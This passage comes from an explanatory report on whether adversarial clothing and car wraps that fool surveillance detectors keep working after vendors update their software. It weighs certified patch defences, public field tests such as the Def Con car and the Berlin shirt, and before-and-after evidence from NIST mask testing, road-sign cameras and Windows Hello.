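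Most objects appear in many copies, so the software has to remove duplicate boxes. It discards a box from a copy if more than 60 percent of that box lies inside a box of the same class from the full image. It groups the remaining boxes by how much they overlap, merges each group into one box, and adds the merged boxes to those from the full image.

The procedure lowers AP by about one point on ordinary pictures. It also takes much more computation, because the detector runs 121 times instead of once. Xiang and colleagues reached 25 images a second with 10 lines in each direction, smaller images and eight graphics cards. A processor inside a roadside camera could not match that. They suggest using the method on stored video or on a sample of frames, which would suit an investigator who has kept the recordings.

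#### Where the guarantee comes from

If a copy of the image has the entire patch blanked out, it looks the same whatever the attacker printed there. A vendor can therefore take an ordinary photograph, blank out the same half, and check whether the detector still finds the person. If, for every position the patch could take, at least one copy that covers the patch passes this check, no patch of that size can hide the person, even one computed with full knowledge of the system.

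The attacker still has one opening, which is the removal of duplicates. A pattern might create a false box in the full image that causes the software to discard the good one. But the false box must contain more than 60 percent of the good box, so it has to overlap the person as well. If $b$ is the person's true box, $b_m$ the box found in the copy and $\tau$ the 60 percent limit, the final results always include a box that covers more than this share of the person:

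$$\frac{\tau\,|b_m|-|b_m\setminus b|}{|b|}$$

The bars denote area, and $b_m\setminus b$ is the part of the found box that lies outside the person's box. If the found box covers half the person and nothing else, the guaranteed share is 0.6 × 0.5, or 30 percent. In their main tests, Xiang and colleagues count any share above zero as a success, so any overlap is enough.

This table gives the share of objects with such a guarantee against one square patch covering 1 percent of the image. The detector is YOLOR, a single-pass model, and KITTI is a collection of driving scenes.

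| Test pictures | Patch far from the object | Patch close to it | Patch on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| VOC, 20 classes | 58.9% | 46.7% | 18.0% |
| COCO, 80 classes | 41.5% | 28.8% | 15.5% |
| KITTI, 3 classes | 82.3% | 48.9% | 10.3% |

A printed shirt is always on the person, so only the last column applies to it. The remaining 80 to 90 percent of objects have no proof of protection, though they are not necessarily easy to hide. When Zheng and colleagues attacked YOLOv3 with T-SEA patches, ObjectSeeker raised AP from 32.20 to 69.16, while NutNet, NAPGuard and PAD all scored above 86. An operator who chooses ObjectSeeker gives up some performance against known patches in return for proven protection for a minority of objects.

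### What a certificate covers

Researchers call such a proof a certificate, and it applies only within stated limits. The first limit is the patch's size, which ObjectSeeker's tests measure as a share of the image. A patch on a shirt takes up more of the image as the wearer approaches. If it covers a fifth of the person, it stays within the 1 percent limit only while the person fills less than 5 percent of the image. Distant people are harder to certify because a patch that fills 1 percent of the image covers more of them. Almost half the objects in COCO are smaller than such a patch, which could hide them completely.

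A certificate for one patch does not cover a person with patterns on both a jacket and a bag. Xiang and colleagues extended the method to two patches, each half as large, by covering two parts of the image at once. On 200 VOC pictures, the certified share was 5.1 percent when the patches were on the object. They could check only a small sample of the possible pairs of positions, so this figure is not fully proven.

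A guaranteed box might also touch only the person's elbow or fill the entire image. That could be enough to raise an alert but too imprecise for a useful crop. When Xiang and colleagues averaged the VOC result over stricter overlap requirements, the share for patches on the object fell from 18.0 to 4.35 percent.

Certificates usually don't cover patterned clothing. The proof requires a copy of the image that hides the whole pattern but leaves enough of the person visible. When the print runs from collar to ankle, any copy that hides it also hides nearly everything except the head. Xiang and colleagues explicitly exclude patches that cover the entire object.

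Each certificate applies to only one version of the detector, because the calculation uses that version's output on the covered copies. A vendor that installs new weights has to recalculate the certified share, which may fall even if ordinary accuracy rises.

The calculation also uses labelled test photographs without an attack, so an operator can't use it to judge whether the system's answer for the person now in view is reliable. *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) examines this problem for image classifiers. Earlier masking methods certify an image only if every partly masked copy gets the same label as the unmasked image. When a patch has fooled the classifier, the unmasked image gets the wrong label but a copy that hides the patch gets the right one, so these methods can't certify the image when a certificate would be most useful.

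Zhou and colleagues get round this by covering up to four areas at once and applying different rules to clean and patched images. Their method reached a certified accuracy of 35.1 percent on patched images from ImageNet, a large public collection, with 16-pixel patches, while the leading earlier method failed completely. A similar certificate would be harder to obtain for live surveillance, because a detector must locate and label several objects.

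### Checking the detector against other evidence

A cross-check compares the detector's boxes with a second source of evidence, such as another model, and issues a warning when the two disagree. DetectorGuard, the earlier defence that Xiang and colleagues set out to improve on, uses a classifier with proven resistance to small patches to mark where objects seem to be. If none of the detector's boxes accounts for a marked area, the system raises an alert.

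DetectorGuard ran much faster than ObjectSeeker but certified fewer objects, 12.0 percent on VOC and 3.0 percent on COCO with the patch on the object. It also raised false alerts on 5.2 percent of unattacked VOC images and 2.4 percent of unattacked COCO images. At the COCO rate, a system that processes 100,000 images a day would raise 2,400 false alerts daily, so many that staff would probably stop looking at them.

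The detector's discarded results can also serve as evidence of an attack. When a patch hides a person, some weak candidate boxes often remain below the confidence threshold. *Fight Fire with Fire* (2023) describes a defence that adds its own specially trained patches, with randomised patterns, to expose an attack. An attacker can evade it by suppressing the candidate boxes as well, but in tests the attacker's patch then had to grow on average from 0.22 to 1.05 times the area of the object. That makes a small patch impractical, but the extra area may be less of an obstacle for a patterned outfit, which already covers much of the wearer.

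A parts check detects a head, a pair of legs or a number plate, and raises an alert when the system finds no whole object around it. Flock's software already detects plates and vehicles separately, so using a plate without a vehicle as a warning sign for a patterned car, such as the Yaris at Def Con, would take little extra computation. Adding a head detector would mean running another model on each frame. The check fails if the pattern also suppresses the part, or if the part is too small to recognise at a distance. A poster of a face or a false plate could trigger the alert with no attacker present.

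Comparing frames takes little extra computation, because the detector has already processed them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a pattern hides a car in 80 percent of photographs and that each miss is independent of the others. The chance of a miss in all 28 photographs would then be about 0.2 percent. But real misses tend to occur together, since the pattern and the model stay the same and the angle changes slowly. A pattern may also work from one side only, like the screens of Hoory and colleagues, so extra frames would add little for a camera that films cars from a single angle and more for one that follows a turning car.

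Requiring only one detection also increases false alarms. If the detector wrongly reports a car in one photograph in a thousand, the chance of at least one false report in 28 photographs is nearly 3 percent. Frigate's median rule avoids most of these errors but is easier to defeat with a pattern.

Comparing sensors gives more independent evidence. A print that changes colours in visible light may not change how a warm body appears to a thermal camera, so a thermal detection with no matching visible one is a good reason for a warning. The system has to align the two images and run a detector on both, and the results will sometimes differ when there is no attack, for example because of a hot engine or pavement as warm as a person on a summer day. An attacker could also design a garment to fool both sensors. A software update can add this check only where the operator has already installed a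 second sensor.

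## Tests on surveillance cameras in use

No public test has tried the same pattern on the same surveillance product before and after a software update. The existing tests each cover a single date. They involve a wrapped car driven past a Flock camera, a shirt held up to a camera running YOLO, and shop-bought garments worn in front of a home security camera. These tests give some idea of whether a pattern worked that day, but even the people who make and sell the patterns can only predict how long it would keep working.

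### The noRecognition car

Swearingen's project started with clothing and at first ran almost entirely in simulation. In *No Recognition*, Wilmore (2026) described the work as it stood in June. The software replaced the plain clothes in pictures of people with a generated pattern, then checked what each of 10 models still detected. Sometimes a model missed only the face, and sometimes it missed the whole person. Swearingen hoped to try the patterns on real cameras by August.

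He did so at Def Con on 7 August, with the car. By then he had run about 31.7 million digital tests, and the number of models had grown to 11. According to TechSpot's *A cybersecurity researcher covered a Toyota in an AI-generated pattern* (2026), he said his patterns could defeat all of them. He told the news site TechCrunch, "We proved it was effective." The models included software used in systems associated with Flock's plate readers, Axon's police body cameras and the facial-recognition company Clearview AI.

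The claim about 11 models refers to different patterns that beat different models. In Fast Company Middle East's *AI security cameras are everywhere. Can these garments scramble them all?* (2026), Swearingen calls beating a single model "a solved problem for me" and says he is still searching for one pattern that works on many. Someone who passes a plate reader, a police body camera and a shop's camera in one afternoon would need such a pattern to evade all three.

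His difficulty in finding it also suggests that some updates should defeat an old pattern. This inference is weak, because 11 models from different sources probably differ from each other more than two successive releases of one product do.

The accounts also differ on what the 11 models are. TechSpot calls them open-source, while Centrum.cz calls them production models. The difference matters because a vendor may train an open-source detector further on its own footage, so a pattern that works against the public version may not work against the product.

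At least one of the 11 detectors came from a camera in the field. The best result against it was 148 misses in 240 cases (61.7 percent), compared with 90 percent against YOLOv5, according to the project's own figures, reported in Assodigitale's *A Def Con un pattern inganna le telecamere Flock*, an Italian news article. The software simulated both the printing and the filming, and Swearingen had full access to the models' weights, so these were white-box attacks under favourable conditions.

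If the 240 cases were independent, the true rate could be anywhere from about 55 to 68 percent because of sampling error alone. It is more likely to be in the lower part of that range, because the project reports the best of a very large number of attempts, and such a result is usually partly due to luck. Testing the same pattern on new images would show how much of the result was luck.

#### One car and one camera

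There is much less physical evidence, with only one public trial. In *An "invisible" car?*, Cluley (2026) reports that the Flock camera recorded the Yaris driving past but its detection software logged nothing. Swearingen said, however, that the wheels had been a challenge. According to Assodigitale, the camera's alert logs have not been published.

Donut Media, the YouTube car channel that helped with the wrap, later released a video in which the result looks weaker. In the tests that Carscoops' *You Can Hide From Flock's Cameras* describes, the camera's software was more than 90 percent confident that it had a vehicle in view when the car had no wrap. With the pattern over the bodywork, the camera still detected the car, and at some moments the pattern seemed to have no effect. The team had to cover the windows too before the camera failed to trigger.

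The video and the August claim are probably about the same test. Carscoops presents the video as a follow-up to the claim, but TechSpot reported in August that Donut Media would release footage of the Def Con test in the coming weeks. If there was only one test, the August reports left out the condition the result depended on.

That condition rules out ordinary driving. It is dangerous, and according to Centrum.cz, Czech law requires the front side windows to let through 70 percent of light, and police can order a car that breaks the rule off the road.

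A rough estimate shows how far short the bodywork pattern fell. According to Swearingen, the Flock camera saves a photograph only if it is at least 75 percent confident that the photograph shows a car. If a car would normally score 90 percent, the pattern has to lower the logit, the measure used earlier to explain transfer, by about 1.1 to bring the score down to 75 percent. In noRecognition's digital tests, a person in an ordinary T-shirt scored 89 percent and the threshold was 25 percent, so a successful pattern had to lower the logit by about 3.2. On the real camera, the bodywork pattern didn't reliably achieve even a third of that reduction.

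The two scores come from different detectors and objects, so the comparison is only rough. But it agrees with the T-shirt tests of Guesmi and colleagues, where printed patches did worse than the same patches pasted into images.

If the cut-off is as high as 75 percent, Flock could also easily counter such patterns by lowering it to 50 percent, which requires no retraining. A pattern would then have to lower the logit twice as far to avoid detection, but the camera would also save more pictures of things that aren't cars. The published accounts don't give the score for the Yaris with its windows covered, so it's unclear whether the lower cut-off would have caught it.

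It is also unclear how much the computed pattern contributed to the result. Covering the windows hides the glass and the shape of the cabin, which probably help a detector to recognise a car. A plain grey wrap over the same surfaces might have worked as well, but Carscoops mentions no such test. If the result came mainly from covering those surfaces, retraining on the pattern would help Flock less, and the detector would have to learn to rely on what was still visible, such as the wheels.

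Carscoops also says that the camera takes account of a vehicle's heat. Covered windows don't hide a warm engine, so if the camera does use heat, heat alone can't have been enough to trigger it.

Cluley explains that the pattern leaves the number plate uncovered because obscuring it is illegal. Flock's software detects plates separately from vehicles, so if it really logged nothing, either it missed the plate as well or it discards plates in frames where it has found no vehicle. The unpublished logs might show which. The difference matters to an operator because, if the software missed the plate, a better plate detector could restore the record.

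None of these reports quotes Flock on the wrap. Little can be inferred from its silence, because for part of August the company sent journalists an automatic reply that its media team was "touching grass and taking a break", according to Mother Jones' *Flock execs are taking credit for catching bad cops now* (2026). Flock has sold more than 120,000 cameras, according to the same article. The test involved one of them, and the reports don't give its software version, so anyone who repeated the drive next year and got a different result couldn't attribute it to a particular update.

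### Weckert's shirt and the Berlin police cameras

The artist Simon Weckert designed his shirt in response to cameras that police had installed at Kotbusser Tor, a busy underground station in Berlin. They are the city's first police-run cameras with object recognition. In *This 'Digital Camouflage' Shirt Confuses AI-Powered Surveillance Cameras*, Koebler (2026) describes trying the shirt in front of a different camera, on which Weckert had installed YOLO. The software drew a box marked "PERSON" around Koebler. The box disappeared when he held the shirt in front of himself, came back when he took it away, and disappeared again when he held the shirt back up.

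The effect switched on and off, so a chance failure of the detector is unlikely, whereas a single drive past a camera can't show that. But Koebler held the shirt up and doesn't describe anyone wearing it, so the demonstration didn't test whether the pattern works despite the creases and movement that weaken a pattern on a body. He also doesn't mention trying an ordinary shirt held the same way, which would have covered just as much of him. The camera also ran the same kind of software that Weckert had used to design the pattern.

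The police haven't disclosed which software runs at Kotbusser Tor. Weckert chose YOLO because many surveillance cameras use some variant of it, but he says he can't be sure the shirt works on the police system. Even if the police do use YOLO, their version may have been trained on different footage, and the comparisons between public detectors suggest that the pattern could then keep most of its effect or lose most of it. Outsiders also can't tell when the police change the software, so someone who tested the shirt successfully at the station wouldn't know whether it still worked a month later.

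Weckert plans to release a new shirt pattern for every new version of YOLO. Old patterns often keep much of their effect on a newer detector, so some of his old shirts may also work against later versions. The larger problem is that camera vendors don't have to follow YOLO's public releases. A vendor may keep one version for years, in which case an older shirt could work better, or it may retrain that version on new footage without any public sign.

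### Garments on sale

A reviewer for the Mozilla Foundation tested anti-surveillance clothing on a home camera made by Imou, a popular brand in Europe. She set the camera to notify her phone whenever it detected a human, then walked in front of it, first in ordinary clothing and then in each product. The foundation's *Antisurveillance Fashion Privacy Review* reports that she went undetected in all four products from Yelo Pomelo and in every garment from AntiAI Clothing.

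Reflectacles, a brand of glasses that block, absorb or reflect infrared light, didn't prevent the notification. They did stop her iPhone from recognising her face and a colleague's Windows computer from recognising his. This difference is expected, since glasses cover part of the face and leave the rest of the person visible to the detector.

The clothing results are better than specialists had expected a few years earlier. In 2019, the machine-learning researcher Heikki Huttunen told the news site Quartz that he didn't think any design then on sale could fool current systems. Xue Lin, who helped develop an optimised T-shirt at Northeastern University, said that even that shirt succeeded less than 60 percent of the time. Quartz's *Anti-surveillance t-shirts don't fool security cameras* gives the shirt's physical success rate, measured on ten videos, as 57 percent in one passage and 63 percent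 in another.

The Imou camera may have had a weak detector, or the reviewer may have been lucky. The review doesn't give the number of walks per garment. If each garment hid its wearer on 60 percent of walks, four garments worn for one walk each would all pass about 13 percent of the time, so four passes wouldn't prove that Yelo Pomelo's clothes work reliably.

There was also no comparison with loud clothing not designed to fool cameras. AntiAI Clothing's range includes an $8 medical mask. If the mask was among the items that passed, something other than its pattern was probably responsible, because a mask leaves nearly the whole body in view. A notification can also fail to arrive for other reasons, such as the app pausing between alerts.

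In a second test, a pose-recognition program that the reviewer had trained with Google's web-based Teachable Machine still detected her in garments that had evaded the Imou camera. A vendor that adds pose recognition for another purpose, such as detecting falls, might therefore defeat these garments unintentionally. Weckert says the Berlin cameras can detect a person lying on the ground, so they may already use pose recognition.

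Of these cases, the pose test comes closest to showing how a software change could affect a garment that works today. However, it compares two unrelated programs, and the review records no retest of the Imou camera with new software.

#### Cap_able's own forecast

The Mozilla Foundation's reviewer also tested patterned knitwear from the Italian company Cap_able, but gives no separate result for it. In The New York Sun's *The Ugly Sweaters That Make You Invisible to Face Recognition Technology*, the company's founder, Rachele Didero, says, "It's not possible that our garments will be protective and efficient forever."

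Didero's company developed the patterns on YOLO and can't test them on proprietary systems such as Clearview AI's, so they may already offer no protection there. A seller gains little by admitting a weakness, so her statement is more credible than a claim of success would be. But it is still a forecast, and she gives no results for a garment before and after an update. The makers of HyperFace, a pattern from 2017, similarly state on their website that they never sold it because its value as camouflage was temporary "and has now passed".

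Cap_able's designs aim to make software label the wearer as an animal, such as a dog, zebra or giraffe. This is a weakness against a detector with as few classes as the one on a Flock camera, which has no "giraffe" label. Thys and colleagues expected the same problem with their teddy-bear patches.

Even when the attack causes a person to be mislabelled, the system still draws a box around them and tracks them. An operator could then find them by searching the records for labels that are unlikely on a city street, such as "giraffe".

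### What each side expects of the next update

In the Quartz article, Huttunen argued that to counter adversarial shirts, a vendor would only have to collect pictures of people wearing them, label the people by hand, retrain the detector and install it. He thought this would take days. The Week's *Adversarial clothing could be the new trend* quotes a similar warning from Digital Trends that newer software may learn to ignore patterns that once caused trouble.

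Laboratory work supports the retraining step, since retraining with PBCAT removed most of the effect of old patches. The steps before and after it are untested in public. None of the reports on these cases identifies a camera vendor that has collected pictures of patterned clothing for training or delivered a detector retrained this way to customers' cameras.

The designers expect to stay ahead of vendors' software by changing their patterns or keeping them secret. Adam Harvey, who devised the face-styling method CV Dazzle, describes it on his studio's website as a strategy that evolves with the technology it opposes. Swearingen says his model produces new patterns every minute, that he withholds the strongest ones from vendors, and that each T-shirt, sweatshirt and neck gaiter in his limited edition carries a pattern generated for one buyer. He made these claims as a seller, during a crowdfunding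 campaign that raised more than $40,000.

Laboratory tests give some support to the idea that attackers can make effective new patterns after an update. A newly computed patch reduced the PBCAT detector's performance more than old patches did. Huttunen also agreed that an attacker could design another shirt for a retrained model, but only with access to that model. Swearingen's new patterns work against the copies of detectors he already has. After an update, he would need either a copy of the new model or patterns made on the old model that also worked on the new one. Nobody has shown either on a camera in use.

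The effect of keeping a pattern secret is harder to judge. A secret pattern is exposed once somebody wears it past a camera, because the recording shows it clearly. But the vendor still has to notice it, and a detector gives no sign when it misses a person. A pattern worn by only one buyer might go unnoticed for years, and a vendor that found it would gain little from training on that design if doing so gave no protection against others.

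Training a detector on the weaker patterns Swearingen has published on his website may also help protect it against the ones he has withheld. The Fraunhofer group found that training on one patch gave some protection against others made by the same method against the same detector. Swearingen's patterns all come from one system, so they may have enough in common for a vendor to benefit in the same way. Only Swearingen, or someone he trusts with the withheld patterns, could test this by trying them against a detector trained on the published ones.

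Withholding the patterns also prevents outsiders from checking how well they work. A buyer can't assume the 61.7 percent result applies to their own sweatshirt, which carries a different pattern, and an operator can't find out whether its cameras are vulnerable to the strongest designs. The pattern on the Yaris is an exception because Flock's engineers can now study it in the video. If Flock trains on it, testing the same car again could show whether the update worked, provided someone records the software version before and after.

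## Before-and-after evidence from other commercial vision systems

Surveillance vendors publish almost no tests of old and new software against the same pattern, but such comparisons exist for face recognition, road-sign cameras and face login. The newer version usually resisted the old attack better, but the improvement varied widely between vendors, and some customers gained nothing because they had the wrong hardware or had left a setting switched off.

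### Face masks in 2020

The largest comparison came out of the COVID-19 pandemic. In early 2020, people in many countries began wearing masks over the lower half of their faces, which gave face recognition developers a strong commercial reason to adapt. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was already testing their software and could run older and newer algorithms on the same pictures.

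Each algorithm scored the similarity between an unmasked portrait from an application for immigration benefits and a border-crossing photograph on which NIST's software had drawn a mask. NIST set each algorithm's threshold so that, without masks, it would wrongly match no more than one in 100,000 pairs of different people. The failure rate is the share of same-person pairs that the algorithm failed to match at that threshold.

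*Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 6A* (Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka, July 2020) covered 89 algorithms that developers had submitted before the pandemic. The best failed on about 0.3 percent of unmasked faces and about 5 percent of faces with the largest mask. Others failed on fewer than 1 percent of unmasked faces but on 20 to 50 percent of masked ones. The same team's *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 6B* (November 2020) added 65 algorithms submitted after mid-March, for which the corresponding failure rates on masked faces were 10 to 40 percent.

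An ordinary mask multiplied the typical older algorithm's failures by 27.7 and the typical newer one's by 20.6, about a quarter less. However, many developers appear in only one of the two groups, so this comparison mixes different companies. The November tables include both an older and a newer algorithm from 32 developers. Eight of the older algorithms are poor baselines because they failed on more than 5 percent of unmasked faces. Among the other 24 developers, 22 did better on masked faces with the newer algorithm and two did worse. The median developer's failure rate fell by 54 percent.

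The table lists eight of these pairs, all for a wide light-blue mask that covers a typical amount of the nose. The survival ratio here is the rise in failures the mask causes on the newer algorithm divided by the rise it causes on the older one.

| Developer | No mask, older | No mask, newer | Mask, older | Mask, newer | Survival ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fujitsu | 1.80% | 0.78% | 50.52% | 4.27% | 0.07 |
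| Idemia | 1.11% | 0.48% | 64.69% | 5.39% | 0.08 |
| Tevian | 0.61% | 0.38% | 50.44% | 5.47% | 0.10 |
| Dahua | 0.38% | 0.34% | 17.84% | 6.60% | 0.36 |
| VisionLabs | 0.34% | 0.28% | 5.79% | 3.55% | 0.60 |
| Vigilant Solutions | 1.94% | 1.95% | 68.39% | 49.70% | 0.72 |
| Tech5 | 0.45% | 0.37% | 8.39% | 9.41% | 1.14 |
| Momentum Digital | 0.66% | 1.79% | 26.85% | 57.74% | 2.14 |

The best of these updates removed over 90 percent of the mask's effect, and PBCAT's retraining reduced the effect of an old T-SEA patch by about as much. Ngan and colleagues report that by November 2020 the leading algorithms were about as accurate on masked faces as the leading algorithms of mid-2017 had been on unmasked ones.

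Two vendors' newer algorithms did worse on masked faces than their older ones. Tech5's was slightly worse on masked faces, though better on ordinary ones. Rank One Computing is not in the table because it submitted both of its algorithms after the pandemic began. Its June and November versions each failed on 0.65 percent of unmasked faces, but failures with the same light-blue mask rose from 34.5 to 54.5 percent. A customer who checked the new version only on ordinary photographs would have seen no change. Angioni and colleagues found losses of this kind in laboratory classifiers.

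#### Deliberate fixes and lucky ones

NIST doesn't know which developers designed their algorithms with masks in mind. A tenfold improvement within a year, such as Idemia's, is hard to explain unless the developer did so, and Ngan and colleagues take such gains as evidence that some developers were adapting to masks. Smaller gains could be side effects of general progress, since most of the newer algorithms also improved on unmasked faces.

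The two best results on this mask came from algorithms submitted before the pandemic. Deepglint's algorithm, submitted in November 2019, failed on 2.37 percent of masked faces, and Paravision's, submitted a month later, failed on 2.81 percent. Idemia's updated algorithm, though much improved, still failed about twice as often as either. A customer with a weak product could therefore have gained more by switching to one of these 2019 algorithms than by installing their vendor's update.

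Improvements on one mask didn't always carry over to another. Tevian's newer algorithm failed on 5.5 percent of faces with the light-blue mask, 12.8 percent with a black one of the same shape and 14.4 percent with a red one. Fujitsu's failed on 4.3, 9.9 and 9.0 percent on the same three masks. NIST could not explain the effect of colour. Training mostly on pictures of light-blue surgical masks would account for it, and a vendor that trained on one colour scheme of an adversarial shirt might get similarly uneven results.

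The gains were also larger when the mask left more of the face visible. In July, a mask worn below the nose multiplied the typical algorithm's failures by about 10, one at the usual height by 25 and one near the eyes by 36. For the algorithms submitted after mid-March, the figures were about 6, 20 and 30. The factor fell by 40 percent for the lowest mask but only 17 percent for the highest, which is consistent with the earlier point that updates cannot recover facial detail hidden by a covering.

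#### How far masks resemble patterns

NIST's masks were plain, single-coloured shapes, not patterns computed to fool a model. In its July report, NIST lists masks "advertised to thwart face recognition" among the things it did not test. The people in the photographs were cooperative and mostly looked straight at the camera. The masks were digital, so the tests didn't include the effects of poor fit or of a dark mask on the camera's exposure.

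Masks also interfere with a later stage of the system than most printed shirts do. Before an algorithm can compare a face, it has to find the face and turn it into a template, a compact numerical description. Idemia's two algorithms each failed to produce a template for only about 0.7 percent of pictures with the light-blue mask, so nearly all of the improvement came from comparing faces better rather than finding them better. A shirt designed to hide the whole person from the detector is meant to stop the system before it compares faces at all. The NIST results are therefore good evidence that vendors can adapt to a known obstacle, but they don't measure how well a person detector would adapt to a pattern.

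Adapting an algorithm to masks can lower its failure rate but increase false matches. When both photographs showed a masked face, most algorithms wrongly matched different people 10 to 100 times as often at the same threshold. Idemia's newer algorithm was one of two exceptions. An operator that stores pictures of masked people and searches them later would need to know whether its algorithm has this problem.

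### Altered road signs

Cars read road signs with cameras and detectors much like those used for surveillance, and researchers can buy or borrow the cars. The security company McAfee tested the Mobileye camera in two Teslas from 2016. Stickers that had fooled McAfee's own sign classifier also fooled the camera. The researchers then reduced the stickers to a short strip of black tape, and the camera still read a 35 mph sign as 85 mph. In one test, the cruise control began accelerating the car towards that speed before the driver braked.

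McAfee also tested a 2020 vehicle with the latest Mobileye camera, which did not seem to be fooled, "though our testing was very limited". Mobileye said its more recent versions dealt with such cases. A sizeable share of Teslas on the road still had the older camera, without this improvement, and neither Mobileye nor Tesla had told McAfee of any plan to fix it.

The test doesn't show what made the newer camera more resistant. It could have been better training, a sharper sensor or an added check. In a statement quoted by Fortune (2020), the company said that autonomous vehicles would supplement sensing with other data, such as crowd-sourced maps. A car with a map could reject an 85 mph reading on a 35 mph road even if its detector were as weak as before.

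Newer Teslas had no Mobileye camera and, as far as McAfee could tell, did not read road signs. The attack would fail on them too, but only because Tesla had dropped the feature. The tape is also a poor substitute for a computed pattern because it made a 3 look more like an 8, an error that probably depends less on a model's exact weights.

#### Published attacks on four cars

A larger study suggests that many patterns never work on commercial products in the first place. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four popular car models from 2023 and 2024. They recreated three published attacks designed to hide signs, computing each using two public detectors, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN. They drove the cars past the altered stop signs and 25 mph signs at up to 5 mph, on a car-park roof in bright sunlight.

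The researchers tested 30 combinations of car, sign, attack and surrogate, three times each. The car read the sign correctly every time in 28 combinations and missed it every time in the other two. The attacks therefore had a success rate of 6.67 percent, compared with an average of 51.6 percent for transfer to unseen models in the papers that introduced them. Both successes were against one car's stop-sign recognition, and that car read every altered speed sign correctly.

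Wang and colleagues think one major reason may be how these systems store detected signs. They showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, then drove past where it had been. Three of the four cars still responded as if the sign were there. Ordinary tracking typically keeps a lost object for at most about three seconds, but these cars kept the sign until they had passed it.

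Such a memory makes hiding a sign much harder, because the attack has to work at every moment when the car could recognise the sign. If the detector's results at $n$ moments were independent, the chances of hiding a real sign and of making a false one appear would be

$$P_{\text{hide}}=\prod_{i=1}^{n}p_i\qquad\qquad P_{\text{appear}}=1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-q_i)$$

where $p_i$ is the chance that the detector misses the real sign at moment $i$ and $q_i$ the chance that it accepts the false one. With five moments, an attack that hides the sign 80 percent of the time at each succeeds overall only 33 percent of the time. A false sign that works just 20 percent of the time at each moment succeeds 67 percent of the time.

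The researchers also estimated the effect of memory using printed attacks photographed outdoors, with full access to the detector. One attack, FTE, hid the stop sign 47.5 percent of the time, averaged over distances up to 30 metres. It worked in 88.9 percent of cases within five metres but only 3.1 percent between 15 and 20 metres, so a car with a memory would nearly always recognise the sign as it approached. Including memory reduced FTE's estimated success rate to 5.2 percent. The success rate of the strongest of the three attacks fell from 87.1 to 45.1 percent.

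A surveillance vendor could add a similar software rule that treats a person as present from the first confident detection until they leave the scene. An existing adversarial shirt that fails at one distance or angle would then stop hiding its wearer, with no change to the detector. But the rule would also prolong false detections, so a poster mistaken for a person could produce a persistent alert.

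Such long-lasting memory can't be the whole explanation for the cars' resistance. One car no longer had the stop sign in memory 20 seconds after it disappeared, the shortest gap tested, yet all six attacks on it failed. Both successful attacks were on a car that kept signs in memory. Differences in training data or model design may matter more, but outsiders can't examine either in a closed product.

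The study tested each car at only one time, so it can't show the effect of an update. The paper that introduced FTE had earlier reported fooling one unidentified commercial car, but the method failed on all four cars here. The difference might reflect better software, but it might equally reflect a different supplier. The same ambiguity arises when a shirt pattern computed on a public YOLO model fails against a surveillance camera.

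### Face login on Windows

In 2017, two researchers at the German security company SySS tested Windows Hello, which unlocks a computer when its camera recognises the owner's face. SySS's *Biometricks* describes how they fooled it with a specially prepared paper print of an authorised person. This attack impersonates someone instead of hiding them, but it is physical, and the researchers tried it on successive versions of the same product.

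The researchers used a Microsoft Surface Pro 4, which supported an "enhanced anti-spoofing" setting that was off by default, and a Dell laptop with a separate USB camera, which did not support the setting.

| Windows 10 version | Dell laptop | Surface, setting off | Surface, setting on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1511 | Fooled | Not tested | Not tested |
| 1607 | Fooled | Fooled | Fooled |
| 1703 | Fooled | Fooled | Not fooled |
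| 1709 | Fooled | Fooled | Not fooled |

The print still worked on the Dell after Windows was updated, and on the updated Surface with the setting off. It also worked on version 1607 with the setting on. It failed only when the newer software and the setting were used together, on hardware that supported both.

Users who had set up face login on version 1511 or 1607 and then updated to 1709 also had to set it up again before the print stopped working. SySS doesn't explain why, but the computer may have kept using face data recorded by the old version. A surveillance system that compares faces with a stored watchlist could have a similar problem if a vendor replaces the matching software but keeps the old templates.

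On the two newer versions, the print fooled seven of the nine combinations of build, device and setting that SySS tested. An administrator who checked only the version number would have thought all these computers were protected.

#### The 2025 update

Microsoft fixed another weakness in Windows Hello in April 2025. The public vulnerability record, MITRE's *CVE-2025-26644*, attributes it to inadequate handling of "adversarial input perturbations", meaning changes to the input that mislead a recognition system. According to the release notes, quoted in Thurrott's *Microsoft Quietly Disabled Windows Hello Facial Recognition in the Dark*, face login now requires colour cameras to see a visible face.

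This cross-checks two kinds of image, so an attacker can no longer succeed with something that looks right only in infrared. Users also lost the ability to log in without any light, which infrared had allowed. The equivalent loss would be greater for a surveillance operator, because a camera that required visible and infrared images to agree would miss people at night, when the infrared image is often the only useful one. Raising a warning when the two disagree would be safer than rejecting the detection.

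heise online's *Windows* notes that Microsoft has not explained how the 2025 attack worked. It could be derived from the paper-print attack, in which case the 2017 fix worked until somebody redesigned the attack, or it could exploit an unrelated flaw.

### Face styling and altered photographs

CV Dazzle, an older way of avoiding face recognition, became less effective without a software patch aimed at it. Adam Harvey designed it to break up the face with make-up and hair, and so defeat the face detector that Paul Viola and Michael Jones published in 2001. That detector compares the brightness of neighbouring rectangles, checking for instance that the band across the eyes is darker than the cheeks. Modern face detectors are neural networks that learn their own features from large collections of pictures, so there is no particular reason to expect a style that disrupts those brightness comparisons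 to fool them.

Fawkes and LowKey are programs that slightly alter photographs before people post them online. If a company copies the altered photographs to build a face-recognition system, the system should fail to recognise those people in new, unaltered pictures. Evani Radiya-Dixit and colleagues found that later recognition models could recognise people despite this protection, even when the models' developers had not tried to counter it. They also showed that a developer with access to the programs could train a model to resist them.

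A person can change their make-up after a detector improves, but they can't alter a photograph that a company has already copied. Any protection in that photograph therefore fails once the company has a single later model that defeats it. The same is true for the wearer of an adversarial shirt once an operator has stored the footage.

### Comparing the fixes

The sign study by Wang and colleagues is missing from this table because it has no earlier version to compare.

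| Case | Aimed at the attack? | New hardware or user action? | Fresh attack on the new version? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face masks, 2020 | Probably, for the largest gains | New algorithm | No, masks stayed the same |
| Mobileye camera | Mobileye said newer versions dealt with it | New camera | None reported |
| Windows Hello, 2017 | Apparently | Compatible device, setting and new enrolment | None in the 2017 results |
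| Windows Hello, 2025 | Yes | Colour camera | None reported |
| CV Dazzle | No | New detection method | Wearers can change the style |
| Fawkes and LowKey | Not necessarily | New recognition model | Impossible for photographs already copied |

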